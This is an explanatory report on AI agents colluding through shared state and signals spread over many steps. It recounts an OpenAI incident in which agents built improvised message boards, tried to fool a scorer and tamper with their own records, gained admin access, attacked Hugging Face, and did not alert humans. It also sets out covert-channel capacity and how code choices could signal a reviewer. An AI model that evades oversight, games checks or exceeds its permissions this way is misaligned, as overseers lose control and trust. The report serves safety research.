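# Collusion between AI agents through signals spread over many steps and shared memory

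## What a collusion signal spread over many steps is

Collusion between AI agents is coordination that defeats a check or rule their developers wanted them to uphold. For example, an agent that reviews software might pass faulty work because it has an arrangement with the agent that wrote it. A single message can reveal such an arrangement. But agents now take hundreds of actions in a row and leave files and notes that other agents read, so they could coordinate through a pattern of many small choices, or through those files and notes, without any single output looking wrong.

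### Agents, trajectories and memory

An AI agent is a large language model, a program that generates text, together with software that turns some of that text into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes the agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the result and repeats. Its tools are the actions the software makes available, such as running a command or editing a file. Reid and colleagues add that verbs like "plan" and "collude" describe patterns in a system's outputs and imply no human-like intent. This reading suits the whole literature on collusion, since most of its questions do not depend on what a model intends.

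Each action an agent takes is a step, and the full record of its run is its trajectory. Anthropic's engineering article *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines this record to include outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its trajectory by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The distinction matters for collusion because a second agent often can see only what the first agent left behind, not its trajectory.

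A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the window holds every message, every file the agent has read and the output of every command, according to the documentation. One debugging session can use up tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's performance drops as the window fills. Long projects therefore need storage outside the window. Claude Code reads a file of project notes at the start of every session, and Anthropic describes agent memory in general as structured note-taking in external storage, which lets an agent keep track of its progress across sessions. Persistent memory is stored text that returns to an agent's context in this way.

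Notes that several agents use are also shared state, meaning that one agent can change them and another can later observe the change. Caches, tickets and the code itself can be shared state too. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways agents interact, by direct communication and by modifying a shared environment.

### Why developers let one model check another

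Agents produce more work than people can read. By default, Claude Code asks its user for permission before changing anything on the system, but Anthropic concedes that by the tenth request the user is just clicking through. The company offers review by a second model as one alternative. A classifier can check each command before it runs and block those that look risky. A reviewing agent can check finished work by starting with an empty context and comparing only the diff (the lines that changed) against the user's criteria. Anthropic has also built a system in which one agent plans, another writes and a third evaluates during coding sessions lasting several hours.

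The checker is often a same-model monitor, which runs on the same underlying model as the agent it checks. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Attribution Bias* that coding agents commonly write code and then review their own requests to merge it. Developers do this partly for convenience, but capability is probably the bigger reason. A reviewer has to understand the code, so a developer wants the strongest model available, and that is usually the model that wrote it.

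In the running example used below, a writing agent makes 200 code changes in each of ten sessions, 2,000 in all. A second agent, running on the same model, reviews each change in a fresh context and approves or rejects it. Both agents read a shared notes file and can add to it. Human engineers see the list of approvals but open a change only occasionally.

An approval is evidence that a change is sound as long as the reviewer judges honestly. If the two agents coordinate, the engineers learn nothing about the change from an approval. They may be worse off than with no reviewer, because they rely on the reviewer and have cut back their own reading.

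A same-model reviewer can also be too lenient without any coordination. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models, changing only where the work under review appeared in the conversation. Models rated the same work as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Simply telling the model that it had written the work had very little effect. They think this bias is unlikely to have the same causes as deliberate collusion between models, though the consequences are similar. The reviewer in the running example starts from a fresh context, which should remove most of the bias, but a high approval rate on its own is still weak evidence of collusion.

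### Unsanctioned channels, tacit conventions and hidden codes

Coordination between agents can take three quite different forms, and a finding about one of them often says little about the others.

An unsanctioned channel is readable communication through a route that nobody intended for that purpose. The largest known example comes from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to the safety research group Redwood Research. In the running example, the writer might leave a plain request to the reviewer in an old ticket. Anyone who opened the ticket could read the request, so the hard part for a monitor is knowing where to look. Using such a channel is not necessarily collusion, since two agents might use it to pass on a harmless tip about a broken test.

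A tacit convention is matching behaviour that agents reach without exchanging any message about it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game, designed by Shi and colleagues, in which such a convention can form. Over ten episodes, two agents each solve a task and then judge the other's work. The rule permits an agent to accept its peer's work only after reading the complete log of how the peer did it. But the logs are typically between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long and the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the rule requires them to reject. Because the peer's work is correct in 87% of episodes, an agent that follows the rule keeps receiving feedback that its verdict was wrong. By the fourth episode of one run, an agent had written to itself, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted its peer's work. Its peer had drawn the same lesson.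 In Shi and colleagues' original study, agents started to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of trajectories across ten models.

Neither agent has to propose anything for this to happen, and neither is instructed to cheat. The loss, the 13% of cases wrongly accepted, is easy to overlook because accepting everything is right the other 87% of the time. Economists have long known this pattern from markets. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, which were not language models and had no channel between them.

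Agents that use a hidden code do send each other messages, but they encode them to look like ordinary work. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) instructed agents at a blackjack table to collude over card counts through public signals. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell the colluding games from the honest ones unless they had first seen examples of the type of code in use. The agents at OpenAI and those in the verification game reached their arrangements without being told to collude. Most of the evidence for unprompted collusion comes from cases like those two.

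A monitor has to look for each of the three forms differently. It can read an unsanctioned channel once it has found it. It may read a message that contains a hidden code and see nothing odd. A tacit convention leaves no message to find, so the monitor has to compare what the agents do with what the rule requires. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish explicit, tacit and steganographic collusion, although their "explicit" covers any open discussion of a joint strategy, including over a permitted channel.

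Real cases can also change from one form to another. Suppose the reviewer in the running example concludes that rejections for missing test logs always turn out to be mistaken. While that conclusion stays in its private memory, any matching behaviour is a tacit convention. Once the reviewer adds the conclusion to the shared notes file, both the writer and the engineers can read it.

### The definition of 2024

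Formal work on the subject starts with *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), which defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. Collusion is secret when the agents communicate through hidden channels that look innocuous, using steganography, the practice of concealing that a message exists.

In their model, agents communicate through channels, which are like shared message logs, and a monitor can read every channel. To hide something in this traffic, the sender and receiver must agree on a set of possible hidden messages and on how to encode and decode them, without discussing it openly. Copies of the same language model may find this easier because they tend to make the same choices without being told what to choose. Two copies of GPT-4, the strongest model tested, picked the same random integer about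 half the time, the same simple encoding scheme about 56% of the time, and the same complex scheme about 16% of the time. In group tests with an overseer, GPT-4 agents coordinated undetected in about 26% of attempts.

Motwani and colleagues also set out when secret collusion pays. Let an agent's objective J be the sum of two parts, J = g + h. Here g measures how well the agent achieves its main goal, say the return on an investment portfolio, and h measures how well it keeps to the conditions attached to that goal, such as not committing fraud. They then make two assumptions:

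- Collusion improves the main goal equally whether or not it is secret, so g(secret) = g(open) > g(honest).
- Agents lose on the conditions only if the monitor catches them, so h(secret) = h(honest) > h(open).

Secret collusion then beats honest work, because g is higher and h is the same. It also beats open collusion, because h is higher and g is the same. Motwani and colleagues also rank honest work above open collusion, but that requires a further assumption beyond these two, that the penalty for getting caught exceeds the gain from colluding. The argument requires only an objective that leaves out something the developer cares about, not an intent to deceive.

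The definition is a good starting point, but it concerned messages. Motwani and colleagues include interactions that are "communicative or otherwise" in their abstract, but their formal model covers symbols sent over a channel and their experiments use text. The 2,000 code changes in the running example are different because each has its own job, the receiver may not come across it until days later, and it travels through the codebase, which no one listed as a communication channel. By 2026 the descriptions had widened, and Reid and colleagues list the amount or timing of a bid as possible carriers of a signal, along with the choice of words and topics.

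Motwani and colleagues' assessment of model capability is also dated. They found that 2024 models could not manage advanced steganography, and concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk. Rose and colleagues cite later work by Rippin and colleagues (2026) showing that language models can carry out secure steganography when they have a coding environment and suitable shared resources.

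### What paraphrasing and per-step monitoring assume

Paraphrasing is a common defence against signals hidden in messages. A model rewrites each message before it reaches the receiver, keeping the meaning but changing the wording, which should break a code that depends on particular words. Motwani and colleagues prove that even a perfect paraphraser leaves a hidden channel whose capacity can be as large as the semantic entropy of the messages, which is roughly the freedom an agent has over what to say rather than how to say it. For example, if the sender can choose which of two true facts to mention, the receiver can still tell which one it chose after the message is rewritten.

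A per-step monitor judges each action without any memory of earlier ones. Claude Code's command classifier is close to this, and so is a reviewer that sees only the diff. This kind of monitor can stop a harmful command before it runs, and a reviewer that never sees the writer's reasoning cannot be swayed by it.

Both defences work on one output at a time, so using them against collusion assumes that the signal is in that output. This is often reasonable, since a plain request to approve a bad change is visible in the message that contains it. A stronger argument for checking single steps is that the flaw the collusion is supposed to let through must still appear somewhere. In the running example, it is in one of the 2,000 changes, and an honest check able to recognise it there would not need to find the signal. But the check in this example is the reviewer, whose honesty is in doubt.

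The writer could instead signal through choices between equally good ways of making a change. An observer can't learn anything from one such choice, because an honest writer would have to make it too. A paraphraser that rewrites the agents' messages leaves these choices unchanged. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who set out to anticipate threats that few people have yet observed, argue that coordination can be indistinguishable from benign interaction even to someone who sees all the communication. Whether that holds for a long series of code changes depends on what the changes look like together, and a per-step monitor checks only one at a time.

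## How isolated agents at OpenAI came to share a message board

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart turned a store of software packages into a message board, and several hundred of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case of agents coordinating through shared state, and it did not depend on hidden signals. Two detailed accounts came out on August 26, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

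### Notes in a package repository

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers with restricted access to anything outside. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package repository, instead of from the internet. Agents in otherwise isolated sandboxes shared this repository, and many used the same credential. Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see which packages others had requested.

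The board grew out of tasks that depended on files the agents could not get. On May 8, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents it could not reach. While looking for a way around the restriction, it wrote a file into the repository, apparently not as a message to anyone. Four days later, another agent could not get a protein database file it needed for its task. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file and left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its reasoning about the idea ended "but likely no", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

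From May 13, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. The credentials OpenAI had issued for downloading packages also let agents write files, so the agents could run the board without breaking anything.

OpenAI's staff noticed the board more than once. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using it and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert because agents were probing OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities in software, and found, without having to decode anything, that its agents were using the repository as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts both episodes among the warnings that the company missed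 or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The run went on for another week, until the agents' traffic made the repository crash late on July 4. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new work and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. On July 6 they switched to a fresh copy without the old messages. OpenAI describes clearing the board as a side effect and says the people leading the response, who were dealing with a security breach, were not aware of the board or what it meant.

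### The board returns in folder names

OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 with tens of thousands of agents. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, which covers a conference talk by two OpenAI researchers. By July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) explains that they created folders and used the folder names as messages, instead of leaving notes in files. Creating a folder took no more access than installing a package, so the new restrictions did not prevent it.

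METR traced the main board to a single agent, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It was searching the repository for useful information when it discovered that it could create folders. About seven hours later it concluded that its task was impossible. By then it had also noticed how many other agents were using the repository, and it created a folder, using the folder's name to ask them for ideas. Three hours after that, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a smaller board elsewhere in the repository about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it.

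The agents of July invented the board again, at least twice in one day, rather than inheriting it from the agents of May and June. The rebuild had removed the earlier messages but not the conditions that produced them. Every agent could still read and change a shared repository, and some agents still had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI had also trained the model behind most of the July activity while the first board existed. The programmer Simon Willison, in his timeline of OpenAI's talk, dates the start of that training to June 11, about a month after the first note. The model may have learned in training that leaving messages in shared places helps, or it may have been capable enough to work this out that day. These explanations are hard to tell apart because OpenAI locked the model away after the incident and METR could not run it.

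Besides the folder names, METR found agents communicating in at least three other ways within the repository, and through services outside OpenAI. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the communication inside the repository. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository, addressed to no one, and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, responders disabled 311 separate repositories inside Artifactory that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then removed Artifactory from that research environment.

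### What the agents were trying to do

By METR's count, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the main board between July 8 and July 13 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The board held about 70,000 items. About 6,000 were files, and the rest were mostly short messages in heavily abbreviated English.

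An ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and bring back a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the paper by ExploitGym's designers and inferred that the scorer would read each agent's trajectory and reject any flag obtained in another way. They therefore devoted most of their work on the board over the next two days to fooling the scorer. Some agents tried to replace their target program with an easier one, and others tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

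The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. Agents hoped that data stored there would show how the scorer worked. METR had an AI classifier label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifier labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' trajectories, and 21 as wanting to help peers. METR did not check these labels in detail. Before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, the agents had run their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

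None of this improved their scores. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

On July 9, PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The successor decided to delegate and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

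Some of the work could make an agent fail its own task. For example, agents wanted to know whether shutting down a target program would make the system load their easier version in its place. If the system did not, the agent that ran the experiment would lose its target and almost certainly fail. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into such experiments. In one case, an agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another volunteer announced an experiment that might crash its sandbox and never posted again, and its trajectory ends shortly after the announcement.

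Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose by sacrificing themselves for the group, because they had already seen the flag for their task and assumed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Recruiters used this as an argument, and one volunteer reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that still had a chance could decide differently. The agent that first suggested leaving a script behind to report on the scorer after submission deleted its own script minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. Still, METR did not notice agents free-riding on the others' work, and most agents shared what they found even when sharing didn't help their own task.

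The agents also developed conventions, such as posting holds and vetoes to avoid interfering with each other's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. But one agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and others complained that peers ignored their requests to pause. METR is unsure how much the coordination helped, since the agents had not found a general way past the scorer by the end of the period METR studied.

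Two agents came up with the idea of a personal mailbox, a folder where other agents could leave them messages, within about five hours of each other, and METR believes the second did not copy the first. Agents also often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context to make sense. METR suggests that they may already have shared the missing context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This is consistent with Motwani and colleagues' finding that copies of a model often make the same choice without discussing it.

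### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI treats the incident as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend. That explains why the agents cheated. The company attributes their cooperation to the tasks, the model's persistence, the shared repository and the training.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, which is more than the share that went unsolved. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so its models may have solved some of these tasks by other means.

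OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working for a long time, and its persistence made the effect of these tasks worse. The model rarely gave up, and the more reasoning an agent was allowed, the more likely it was to find the board and join in. The effect of more reasoning is hard to separate from that of task difficulty, because an agent with an unsolvable task has more reason to use its whole budget. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two coauthors examined the scoring and found that an agent that admitted failure got the same result as one caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune.

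The shared credential made the first board possible, but it doesn't explain the second, which appeared after OpenAI had removed the credential. Both boards used a service that many agents could write to and read from.

OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and gives them a tool for exchanging messages. It believes this taught the model that collaboration is beneficial in general. OpenAI reports that, in rare cases during training, agents without the tool found their own substitute. Typically, one agent wrote a note in a shared system, either as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another agent found the note, inferred that others were present, and started using the same place to ask for answers or share them. Training then reinforced the behaviour.

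OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, had risen sharply. Training may therefore have changed what agents did with a channel more than how often they opened one. The account is plausible, but it comes only from OpenAI. METR's investigation did not cover training, and neither report compares the model with one that never had the collaboration tool.

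The company adds that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

### A readable channel that no agent reported

The board was an unsanctioned channel, but the agents did not disguise their messages as anything else. They even chose folder names that sorted to the top of the list, where others would see them first. The messages were abbreviated, and METR often needed the surrounding context to follow them. METR also identified 28 encrypted files, but these were in a standard format that is easily recognized as encryption.

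The coordination still counts as collusion because the agents worked together to fool an automated scorer, even though that scorer did not exist. METR's searches found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well these agents could have hidden their messages from a monitor that was reading them.

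It is more informative about what agents do when they see others break the rules. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 trajectories, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some raised their concerns on the board instead. This is discouraging for the running example, in which the engineers rely on one agent to report another's bad changes. But nobody had asked these agents to check their peers, and a reviewer with clear instructions and an easy way to reach the engineers might behave differently.

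The agents also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, adding its production instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI gives no similar figure for improvised communication. The company attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of events, which may be true of the attack, but improvised boards seem to be more common. OpenAI's researchers told METR that these models had tended to create them since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức* reports that, by October, OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for other unusual activity by its agents and had notified more than 100 organisations, though a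 notification did not necessarily mean that agents had broken in.

One limitation of METR's findings is that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis, because there was far too much material for three people to read. These analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to check, and it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had obtained approval from the message board. METR saw no specific sign that either analyst was lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed.

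## What can carry a signal: actions, files, timing and memory

OpenAI's agents sent messages in folder names, which nobody had designed for that purpose. Computer security researchers have studied such routes since the early 1970s, because programs belonging to different users already shared machines then. Much of their work applies to agents that share a repository.

### The confinement problem

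Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence, but there is generally no sign of a leak.

Lampson listed several routes by which the program can leak data. It can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file or send a message. It can also encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see, or vary the load on the machine so that another program can detect the change in speed. He called the bill a legitimate channel and reserved the term "covert channel" for things like the load, which are not meant to carry information. A code change in the running example resembles the bill because it has to reach the reviewer and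 can carry extra information.

His first requirement was that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A reviewer that starts each change with a fresh context would meet this requirement, but the shared notes file lets it carry information from one change to the next.

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends his confinement problem from specified programs to learned agents that act strategically. The problem is probably harder for these agents, since an analyst can read a conventional program to see which channels it uses but can't do the same with a language model.

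Later researchers use "covert channel" more broadly and distinguish storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the receiver later reads. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes and the receiver measures the delay. The history site Multicians describes an early example on the Multics operating system, in which a user typed "trojan horse" into one process and another process printed it a little later with a few stray X's. The programmer who tells the story concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel.

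Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, notes that storage and timing channels are not fundamentally different, since a storage channel becomes a timing channel if the two sides coordinate by a clock instead of a stored variable. The difference still matters in practice for language models, because a model works on text and can detect a delay only if a tool reports one, for example in a timestamp.

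Most of this research is about secrecy, but the engineers in the running example have no secret to protect. They worry about integrity, because something other than the quality of the code could decide the verdict. Gligor also covers integrity, using the example of a payments program that contains hidden malicious code. An untrusted user sends the program instructions through a covert channel, and it prints cheques it should not. The approvals in the running example correspond to these cheques.

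### Noninterference

The strictest definition of a system without such channels comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. To state this exactly, take any sequence of commands w from all users, and let w′ be the same sequence without the commands of group G. Group G does not interfere with user u if

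output to u after w = output to u after w′, for every possible w.

For example, suppose group G can create and delete a file. If u asks whether the file exists, the answer must be the same whatever G has done.

The writer and the reviewer can't meet this condition, because the reviewer has to see the writer's code. But Goguen and Meseguer also define noninterference for particular commands. The engineers could require that the writer's use of ticket labels has no effect on the reviewer, even though its code does. For the code itself they would need a weaker condition, such as requiring the reviewer to give the same verdict on any two equally sound changes. Nobody can test this for every pair of changes, and people will disagree about which are equally sound, but it is still a useful statement of what an honest review requires.

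### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Noninterference defines the goal but doesn't tell an engineer where to look for channels. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) offers a procedure for that:

1. List everything that more than one process can observe or change, and divide it into attributes. A file's contents, its size and whether it is locked are separate attributes, because a process may be able to see one of them and not the others.
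2. List every operation the system offers, such as reading, writing or locking a file.
3. For each attribute and operation, write M if the operation can modify the attribute and R if it can reveal something about it.
4. Add the indirect cases. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. Any operation that shows this list might then reveal something about the passwords, so it gets an R for the password file as well. Repeat this until there is nothing left to add.
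5. Examine every attribute that has both an M and an R.

An attribute with both marks is only a candidate for a storage channel. The channel exists only if the sender can change the attribute, the receiver can detect the change, and the two have some way to start the exchange and keep their actions in order.

Kemmerer tried the method on a small file system with eight operations. Five attributes had both marks. He then ruled out cases in which the receiver would learn nothing useful, the sender and receiver were the same process, or the two could already communicate legally. This left two attributes that don't look like places to put a message: whether a file was locked, and which processes had it open.

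The method increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel, but Kemmerer does not claim that it guarantees this. A plain-English description of a system can miss channels that appear only in the finished code, such as a list with a maximum length that one process can fill. The University of Texas lecture slides *Detecting Covert Channels* say that the method does not work for timing channels. Kemmerer does use it to find one, but only after adding a clock to the list of attributes and applying different criteria.

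### The matrix for two coding agents

Suppose the writer and reviewer also share a set of tickets with labels and a build cache, which stores results so that unchanged code doesn't have to be rebuilt. The table simplifies Kemmerer's matrix by listing agents instead of operations, and adds a column for the engineers.

| Attribute | Can the writer change it? | Can the reviewer observe it? | Do the engineers look at it? |
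|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the current change | Yes | Yes | Occasionally |
| Repository history | Yes, by adding changes | If it opens the history | Rarely |
| Text of the notes file | Yes | Yes, and it can add text | When they open the file |
| Contents of the build cache | Yes, by building code | Through how fast a build runs | No |
| Ticket labels | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Order of the writer's actions | Yes | Through the history or timestamps | No |

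Every row is a possible channel from the writer to the reviewer. The notes file and the verdicts, if the writer can see them, can also carry signals back to the writer. Kemmerer requires the two sides to keep their actions in order, which the agents do without extra effort because a review follows every change.

The column for the engineers matters because two colluding agents would have a reason to prefer a carrier that the engineers don't read. The engineers can read the notes file, so the other rows are still relevant even though both agents are allowed to write in that file. Kemmerer's rule would exclude those rows, because it ignores any channel between two processes that may communicate directly.

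The reviewer starts with a fresh context and sees one change at a time. It can receive a signal contained in the current change, but it can receive a pattern spread over 200 changes only if it opens the repository history or an earlier reviewer left notes.

An agent can also send a signal indirectly. If an automatic tool sets ticket labels from the descriptions of changes, an agent that writes the descriptions can influence the labels without having permission to edit them. An agent may also have more access than its official tools suggest. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), an analysis of coding agents as operating systems, found that file restrictions apply only within the tool that implements them, so an agent can reach the same files with a shell command. An engineer filling in the matrix should therefore assume that an agent with a shell can read and change most of what is on its machine.

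*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, lists the channels that would remain even under tight restrictions. An agent could still signal through the timing of its calls, the length of its outputs, whether it makes a call at all, and its choice among several legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings. Its designers accept that they can reduce these channels but not eliminate them. A coding agent has many choices of the last kind, because there is usually more than one good way to write a change.

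### How much a choice can carry

A free choice among k equally natural options can carry at most log₂ k bits, so a choice between two options can carry one bit and a choice among eight can carry three. If each of the writer's 200 changes in a session contains one free choice between two options, the session can carry at most 200 bits. All ten sessions can carry at most 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of ordinary text.

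These figures are upper limits, and two things usually lower them. One is that the options are rarely equally natural. Suppose honest writers take one option 90% of the time, and a signalling writer keeps to the same proportions so as not to stand out. The most a choice can then carry is its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is:

H = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

That comes to about 94 bits per session.

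Noise also reduces how much information gets through. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, measure this amount as the entropy of the sender's message minus the uncertainty left about it after the receiver sees the result. If the two options are equally natural but the reviewer misreads one choice in ten, the remaining uncertainty is again 0.47 bits. About 0.53 bits per choice get through, or 106 per session.

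Agents can also combine several carriers. Gligor calls the result an aggregated channel and warns that analysing carriers one by one does not give the maximum rate when they can operate in parallel. In the running example, an engineer who considered the ticket labels and the order of changes separately could underestimate how much the two agents can exchange.

Collusion needs very little of this capacity. If the signal is in the change that the writer wants approved, it needs only one bit to mean "approve this one". If the signal is somewhere else, such as in a ticket, it also has to identify the change, which takes 8 bits for one change in 200 and 11 bits for one in 2,000. With room for 200 bits, the writer could also spread a one-bit message over many choices, so that it survives even if the reviewer misreads some of them. These figures don't show whether a monitor could notice the resulting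 pattern.

### Why limits on bandwidth miss short messages

In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense included limits for covert channels in its criteria for secure computers. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a rate above 100 bits per second "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and considers a rate below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. It recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

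These limits make sense for keeping large files secret, since a one-megabyte file takes about three months to leak at one bit per second. They are of little use against collusion between a writer and a reviewer, because the 8 bits that identify a change would take eight seconds to send at the rate the guideline considers acceptable. Spread over an eight-hour session, 200 bits amount to one bit every 144 seconds, which is about 14 times slower than the rate at which the guideline recommends keeping records.

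Moskowitz and Kang show that even a channel with zero capacity can be dangerous, because capacity is a long-run average rate. For example, a noiseless channel might take 1 unit of time to send the first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and twice as long for each bit after that. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate n/(2ⁿ − 1) approaches zero as the message gets longer. Yet a four-bit message arrives without error after 15 units.

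They therefore propose using a small message criterion alongside capacity. It specifies how much leakage is acceptable in terms of the message's length in bits, the time it takes, and how faithfully it arrives. The system's designers choose the values. In the running example, the engineers would have to rule out even a single bit that arrives unreliably over ten sessions. Slowing the agents down would not achieve this, since the reviewer can wait.

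### How agents could share a code without discussing it

A single bit is useful to the writer only if the reviewer knows which choice means "approve". People would normally have to agree on this in a conversation, which a monitor could read. Two agents might not need that conversation, for three reasons.

The writer and the reviewer may have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Copies of a model often make the same choice, as Motwani and colleagues found with GPT-4, so the writer can estimate how the reviewer will read a choice by considering how it would read that choice itself. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied coordination games in which some models were told that their partner was an identical copy. Models told this reasoned much more often about which option would stand out to both players, and this reasoning mostly replaced simpler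 guesses about what the other would pick.

Different models can also have enough training in common to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate often coordinate on an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tests whether fully isolated instances of a model can coordinate with no history of interaction, and suggests that any success probably reflects focal points acquired in training. OpenAI's account of its message boards also raises the possibility that training can teach a model where to leave and look for messages.

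Finally, agents can inherit a convention from stored notes. *Ring-0 by Default* found that coding agents load their notes as instructions in later sessions, and that nothing protects the notes from tampering. A convention that one agent writes down could therefore reach every later agent that reads the file, though those agents might not adopt it. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) found that an agent may see a convention from another model family without adopting and keeping it. A convention in notes is also easier to detect than one in shared weights, because an engineer can read the notes.

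### What tests of tacit coordination have found

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of focal points in language models. The test used 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had given to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. A model had to pick an option, guess what a partner would pick, or try to choose the same option as its partner. Aharon and colleagues ran each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

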